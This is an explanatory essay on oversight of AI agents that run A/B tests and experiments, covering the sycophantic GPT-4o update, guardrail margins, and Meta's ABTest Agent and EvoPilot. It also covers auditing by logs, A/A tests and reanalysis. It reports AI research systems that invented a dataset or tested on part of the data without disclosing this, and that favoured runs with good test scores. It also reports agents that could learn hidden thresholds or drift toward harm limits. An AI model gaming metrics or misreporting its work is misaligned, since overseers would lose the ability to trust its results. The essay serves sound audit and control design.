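The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in its A/B test because no launch metric measured its main fault. OpenAI's release process included offline tests, hands-on checks by experts, a small A/B test, and safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly concerned harm by malicious users. As OpenAI acknowledges, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and researchers were working on related issues such as emotional reliance, but none of this had become a test that a new model had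 to pass.

The A/B test used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The update had also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because, if users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, the ratings that train a model to flatter also improve its test results.

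Accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, citing the New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

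The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the evidence is only qualitative. The new tests can catch sycophancy if it recurs. The power to block on qualitative evidence matters more for problems that no metric covers, because a tester can still notice them. A company loses that protection if it lets an agent decide launches from metrics alone.

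### Unmeasured harm and losses inside the margin

The shop's two guardrails would not stop the false message that only two pairs of shoes are left, because the message makes no payments fail and barely slows the page. A guardrail on returned orders might reveal some of the harm, as review ratings did at Airbnb, but only if someone thought of it beforehand. The shop cannot solve this by adding every metric it can think of, because each new guardrail requires a larger test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* notes that experimenters hesitate to include some guardrails for this reason, and that they manage risk poorly if they still consider those metrics informally when deciding.

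A margin also sets how much harm an agent may cause. If showing more advertisements raises revenue but reduces watch time, and the company allows a 1% loss of watch time, an agent that searches for the highest revenue within that limit will tend to choose a change that loses close to 1%. YouTube's agent has the limit in its prompt. AgentX stores guardrail outcomes with its failed experiments, so an agent could learn roughly where an undisclosed threshold lies. None of the three papers reports an agent exploiting a margin, but selecting the highest-scoring changes could produce losses close to the limit even if the agent had no intent to exploit it.

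Spotify's separate test for significant declines can, in a large experiment, block a change whose loss takes up most of a generous margin. It is less useful against small losses. Suppose the margin is 0.5% and the experiment is large enough that a harmless change passes 80% of the time. A change that lowers the metric by 0.2% would pass about 39% of the time, and the test for declines would detect it only about 20% of the time. If an agent launched 20 such changes, the total loss would be 3.9%, almost eight times the margin.

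Spotify gives the same example of a 0.2% decline that nobody is watching, and warns that such losses compound and that AI-assisted development creates more opportunities for them. A company therefore also needs a limit on the total loss. The shop could compare its guardrail metrics with those of the holdback group described earlier, and stop launches when the combined loss reaches the limit.

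## Audits and the division of work between model and code

A pre-registered plan and its guardrails protect the shoe shop only if the agent checks correct numbers against them, and a language model can invent a number or copy it wrongly. Several companies therefore let the model choose which procedures to run but have ordinary code compute every number. Audits then check whether the model chose sound procedures and whether the code did what people thought it did.

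*AgentX* states that in its experiments on new recommendation models, "an LLM is permitted to be wrong only on judgment". One program reads each score from the raw training log, and another counts the votes when several AI experts assess an idea. Daley and colleagues built Meta's ABTest Agent on the same principle. They cite the PILOT technical report (Lin, Lan and colleagues, August 2026) as describing another system that separates the model's choices from the statistics used to judge them. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports that PILOT leaves statistical decisions, permission checks and lasting changes to its records to deterministic services, which are programs that always return the same output for the same input. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, 2026) describes a platform at Tencent that uses agents only at decision points and ran for 78 days in three business lines.

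### How Meta's agent writes a report

The ABTest Agent has 97 skills, which are written instructions for combining several tools to reach a goal. Only 12 concern fetching and analysing results, the most common request. Another 52 help establish or restore trust in a result: 17 cover statistical validity, 14 the causes of anomalies, nine user assignment, six data readiness and six technical incidents.

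Suppose a team asks an agent to report every morning on how the team's experiment is doing and to flag anything unusual.

1. The model loads the skill for results, which tells it to find out which dates have complete data.
2. It requests results for exactly those dates. The tool rejects dates outside the experiment's lifetime and skips any that the platform has excluded, so a faulty request fails before it produces a number.
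3. It retrieves the platform's own verdicts on the health of the experiment.
4. It fills in a report template. The software refuses to issue the report if a section is empty, or if a table or figure does not point to the stored output of an analysis tool. The model then has to repair the report.

In an earlier version, the model wrote its own Python code to fetch results. This was slower, and mistakes appeared only when the code ran. The model still writes Python for analyses that the fixed tools do not cover. The guarantee is weaker for these analyses because the model decides how to calculate the number and nobody has tested that calculation in advance.

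The agent also answers questions about what metrics mean. Meta's internal documents contradict one another, so the team restricted the agent to material that experimentation experts had checked. This gave the agent less information, but its answers improved.

In a controlled comparison on the three most common kinds of report, the template made matching sections more alike when the team repeated a request. This consistency makes it easier to compare today's report with yesterday's and to notice an omission, but it does not show that the reports are more accurate. The guarantee also covers only tables and figures, so a sentence next to a correct table could still call an insignificant lift a win.

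To check accuracy, experts write test questions with correct answers, and the team runs a set of them every day on simulated data. Another language model grades the responses, and exact checks test for values that a correct answer must or must not contain.

### Missing instructions and free-form answers

A skill works only if the model loads it, and a failure to load one produces no signal, unlike a faulty tool request, which produces an error message. The health check in the third step likewise depends partly on the model following the standing instructions that require it. A company could reduce the risk by having software compare the skills loaded in each session with a list of those the request needs.

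The agent also did worse when Meta connected it to a question-and-answer forum to draft first replies. It had no template to fill in and no stored results to cite, and the share of answers that an AI judge considered correct fell "meaningfully". Daley and colleagues call this the clearest evidence that the template makes the agent reliable. The result is suggestive, but they do not give the size of the drop, and forum questions may be harder than requests for a standard report.

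Neither the tools nor the template stops a user from asking for a week with favourable results. Meta therefore audits completed sessions for requests and suggestions to search across metrics or dates for significance, or to exclude data or extend an experiment after seeing the results. The audit allows such searches for debugging but not as a basis for launch decisions. Daley and colleagues do not report how many such sessions the audit finds or misses. The audit examines sessions after they end, so it can prevent a bad launch only if someone reads its findings before the launch.

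### The 22-point drop at Meta

Correct arithmetic can also hide an invalid comparison. *Verify, Don't Trust* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from another part of Meta, where a system finds more videos for someone who has just opened one. The system includes an "interaction head", a component that rescores candidate videos by considering each one together with the viewer's request. The live version did not use this component because engineers' earlier experiments had given mixed results.

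An early research agent tested the component offline on records of past behaviour, measuring the hit rate, which is the share of clicked videos that appear in the list the system returns. The agent reported that the hit rate had fallen by 22 percentage points and blamed the interaction head. This seemed to confirm that the engineers were right to leave it off.

The team then introduced EvoPilot, a system in which agents plan and run experiments but people approve each round and review the comparisons. Reviewers rejected the agent's explanation, which led to an investigation. Both versions were set to return 600 results. The version with the component did, but the control returned 3,000 because of an older fault in the evaluation code. A list five times as long will contain more of the clicked videos even if its ranking is worse.

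The team confirmed this by changing the control's setting from 600 results to one. The hit rate should have fallen sharply, but it moved by only about half a point. After the repair, the same change cut it to nearly zero.

| Comparison | Difference between the versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early agent | Interaction head, plus 600 results against 3,000 | −22 points in hit rate |
| First retest | Interaction head, with a new base model that also affected the estimate | +4.8 points in hit rate |
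| Matched comparison | Interaction head only, with 3,000 results in both | +3.20 points in hit rate |
| Live A/B test | Interaction head only | +0.66% in successful sessions |

The seven-day live test assigned user accounts at random. It measured the share of eligible sessions with a certain kind of engagement, which showed a statistically significant relative increase of 0.66%. Meta then made the component the default. The retained data contained no guardrail results, so readers cannot tell whether the change harmed anything else.

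The live test is evidence for the interaction head but provides little evidence about EvoPilot, because Fu and colleagues did not compare EvoPilot with another way of working on the same problem. A careful engineer with a reason to look might also have found the fault. The case shows that a finished experiment can support a conclusion with the wrong sign even when code computed the number in each arm.

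### Admitting a comparison instead of a run

EvoPilot's unit of evidence is a pair of versions. Before a round starts, a person approves a protocol that names the shared code, the data, the evaluation program and the only differences allowed between the two versions. Afterwards, a program compares what each version actually did and rejects the pair if it finds any difference the protocol doesn't allow or if evidence is missing. For the comparison to count, a person must also agree that the metric has the meaning intended in the protocol.

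Checking each run separately would not be enough. In another incident, two experiments had complete and traceable results but used different versions of the evaluation program, which defined a combined metric differently. The shoe shop would have the same problem if it counted cancelled orders as purchases in one group but not in the other. Each conversion rate would be correct by its own definition, but the two rates would not be comparable.

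EvoPilot's agents need a person's approval to begin each round. Over 37 days, people approved 20 rounds covering seven lines of research. A round normally cannot close while results are missing. If a person closes it anyway, the system logs the exception and still excludes comparisons that involve the failed versions. EvoPilot also distinguishes changes that brought no improvement from invalid measurements and crashed runs, so a run that crashes for lack of memory is not recorded as evidence against the idea it was testing.

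Under this separation of duties, agents have different permissions, and no agent both produces a result and decides whether it counts. A planner proposes experiments, a worker carries out one approved specification in an isolated copy of the code, and an analyst can read results but not change them. The agent that diagnoses a failure needs separate permission to repair it. AutoLR, which NetEase uses to improve the recommendations in a gaming app, similarly lets agents edit designated model code but not the training and evaluation pipeline.

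Several of EvoPilot's checks did not exist when they would have been most useful:

| Control | When it came into use |
|---|---|
| Human approval for each round; a separate working copy for each experiment | From the start |
| Checks that the intended code change exists and the data match | In use during the study, with later improvements |
| Check that the evaluation data are later than the training data | After a result had to be withdrawn |
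| Block on closing a round with missing results | During the study |
| Automatic comparison of the number of results and the evaluation program | After the study, tested only by replay |

The last row includes the check that would have caught the 22-point error automatically, though people found it during the study. Fu and colleagues later tested ten checks by giving each one a valid case and a copy with a single fault. The checks accepted all ten valid cases and blocked all ten faulty ones. This shows that they work as intended on known faults, but the test did not measure how many unfamiliar faults they would miss or how often they would block sound experiments in daily use.

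### What each audit can detect

| Audit | Procedure | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/A test | Give both groups the same version | Wrong p-values, faulty assignment, early stopping | Faults that only a new version causes |
| Log audit | Read the queries, settings and intermediate results | Searches for significance, undisclosed exclusions | Anything the system did not record |
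| Re-execution | Run the same code on the same data again | Invented, miscopied or altered numbers | Mistakes in the code or the data |
| Independent reanalysis | Have someone else analyse the raw data from the registered plan | Mistakes in the code, wrong definitions | Faults in the raw data |

Both groups in an A/A test get the same version, so any declared effect is false. If the p-values are valid, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% fall below 0.05 and about 15% fall between 0.05 and 0.20.

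Suppose each of the shoe shop's customers visits five times, and the shop's software treats the visits as independent. If the correlation between any two visits by the same customer is 0.25, the true variance is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 times the software's estimate. The shop runs 200 A/A tests.

| p-value | Expected if valid | Typical with the counting error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 10 | 33 |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 30 | 40 |
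| 0.20 to 0.50 | 60 | 54 |
| Above 0.50 | 100 | 73 |

The chi-squared test, used earlier to check group sizes, gives a value of 64 here. With four ranges, chance would produce a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time, so the shop can be sure that its p-values are wrong. Smaller problems are harder to find. Checking every test twice without correction would produce about 17 significant results instead of 10, and chance alone would produce 17 or more about 2% of the time. The shop would notice this problem in only about half of such audits.

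Unlike shuffling the labels of finished tests, a live A/A test can also show how an agent behaves, including when it stops. The agent must not know which tests are real. AgentX already keeps each change behind a switch, so the platform could secretly leave the switch off for a random share of tests and count how often the agent still declares a win. This would not detect faults caused by the change itself, such as a new page that loads slowly on old phones.

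The same idea applies offline, where it means training or publishing the same model twice. Fu and colleagues published one model twice with identical settings and data, and the two hit rates differed by 0.36 points. They then treated smaller differences as noise. This is better than having no benchmark, but a single repeat gives only a rough estimate of the usual variation.

AutoLR, which has no such benchmark, accepts a change if a combined offline score rises by a set amount in one run. The accepted version then becomes the baseline for later experiments. AutoLR has an option to raise the threshold in line with run-to-run noise, but Zhang and colleagues found it switched off. A lucky run could therefore change the baseline permanently, and a series of lucky runs would look like steady progress. Zhang and colleagues call this a "KEEP ratchet".

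AutoLR accepted 3.8% of changes in one part of the app and 5.0% in the other. Suppose the threshold was 0.001, the value Zhang and colleagues use for reference, and measured differences between equally good versions had a standard deviation of 0.0006. About 4.8% of useless changes would then pass, which is close to the share AutoLR accepted. Nobody measured the noise, so it is unclear how many of the accepted changes were real improvements. People still decide which versions enter live tests, which limits harm to users but does not reduce the number of wasted experiments.

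The best evidence for reading logs comes from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which studied two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. A language model judged whether each piece of research contained a methodological fault. Given only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of warnings that were justified, rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

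The paper alone was not enough to show what the systems had done. In one run, a system tested its method on part of the supplied data, and in another it invented a dataset, but neither paper disclosed this. Both systems also preferred research attempts with good test scores, which a finished paper would not reveal because it would show only the winning attempt. Luo and colleagues established this preference by reversing the test scores of five attempts, so that the weakest appeared to do best, while leaving the training and validation scores unchanged.

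These systems used older models, so newer ones may make fewer such mistakes and newer auditors may find more of them. Research papers also differ from A/B reports, but the main point should still apply, because a summary of the guest checkout test will mention an abandoned metric only if the agent chooses to include it.

Auditors need complete logs. From 4,250 log records, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed 1,586 finished evaluations, but only 480 of these had a record of the acceptance threshold. Guardrail data survived for only some evaluations in one part of the app, and no permanent record linked offline candidates to their live tests. An auditor therefore could not establish whether a particular launched change had passed the rules. At Meta, only nine of EvoPilot's 20 rounds had complete operating records.

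**Re-execution and reanalysis.** Rerunning the early agent's code would have reproduced the 22-point drop, because the fault was in the code. An independent analyst could have found the fault by counting the results in each list, but not by starting from the two hit rates. Reanalysis therefore has to start as close to the raw data as possible.

Outsiders often cannot do this. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports an A/B test of a digital-avatar agent on the shopping service Taobao Live, with 1,581,494 visitors in the control group and 395,276 in the treatment group. Readers can check that these counts fit the planned 80/20 split (p = 0.89). But the platform's data did not include the statistical test, p-value or confidence interval for the effect, so the paper repeats the platform's verdict and readers have to trust it.

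### Objections

**An experiment can report correct numbers for a question that was chosen to produce a particular answer.** Dividing the work between model and code does not prevent this, as the requests for a favourable week at Meta showed. For launch decisions, the platform therefore also has to enforce the registered plan, much as EvoPilot accepts only the comparison that a person approved.

**An AI auditor may miss the same faults as the agent it audits.** If two auditors each miss 26% of faults independently, only about 7% get past both. If they miss the same faults, the second catches nothing new. EvoPilot gives its agents separate permissions, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did the planning, experiment changes, analysis and repairs, so the agents may well make the same errors.

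Auditing with a different company's model may not be enough. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, GPT-5.4 reviewed analyses by Claude agents and agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 28 of 40 cases (70%). But the AI and the human majority would also have agreed about 70% of the time if each had passed analyses at random at the rates given earlier, 86% and 78%. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the AI found the same faults as the human reviewers.

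A company can measure the overlap by planting faults. It could take 100 sound experiments, drop an unfavourable day or change a metric in half of them, and see what each auditor finds. The unaltered half would show how often each auditor raises false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. Suppose ten of 100 experiments are faulty, and an auditor judges 74% of both the faulty and the sound ones correctly. It will flag about seven faulty experiments and 23 sound ones.

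**Human review capacity does not grow with the number of tests.** If a proper review takes two hours, 100 tests a week would occupy five engineers full time. Quick review is a poor substitute, since most reviewers who saw only a summary approved analyses that agents had selected to suit a belief.

Random sampling considerably reduces the work of review if a fault is common. If a fault affects 10% of tests, a random sample of 20 has at least an 88% chance of including an affected test, whether the agent ran 100 tests or 10,000. If it affects 1%, the chance is only about 18%. The shop should therefore review every test that leads to a launch, as well as a random sample of the rest. At AgentX's rate of ten qualifying changes in three weeks, reviewing the launches would add only three or four reviews a week.

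People can also turn each fault they find into an automatic check, as Fu and colleagues did with the mismatched lists. Their catalogue contains 38 incidents, but an entry is only advice to the agents until someone writes a check that enforces it. Automatic checks leave reviewers more time for unfamiliar faults. Reviewers should use some of that time to examine successful results as well as disappointing ones, because a false gain of 0.07% looks like any other success and attracts less suspicion than a 22-point drop.
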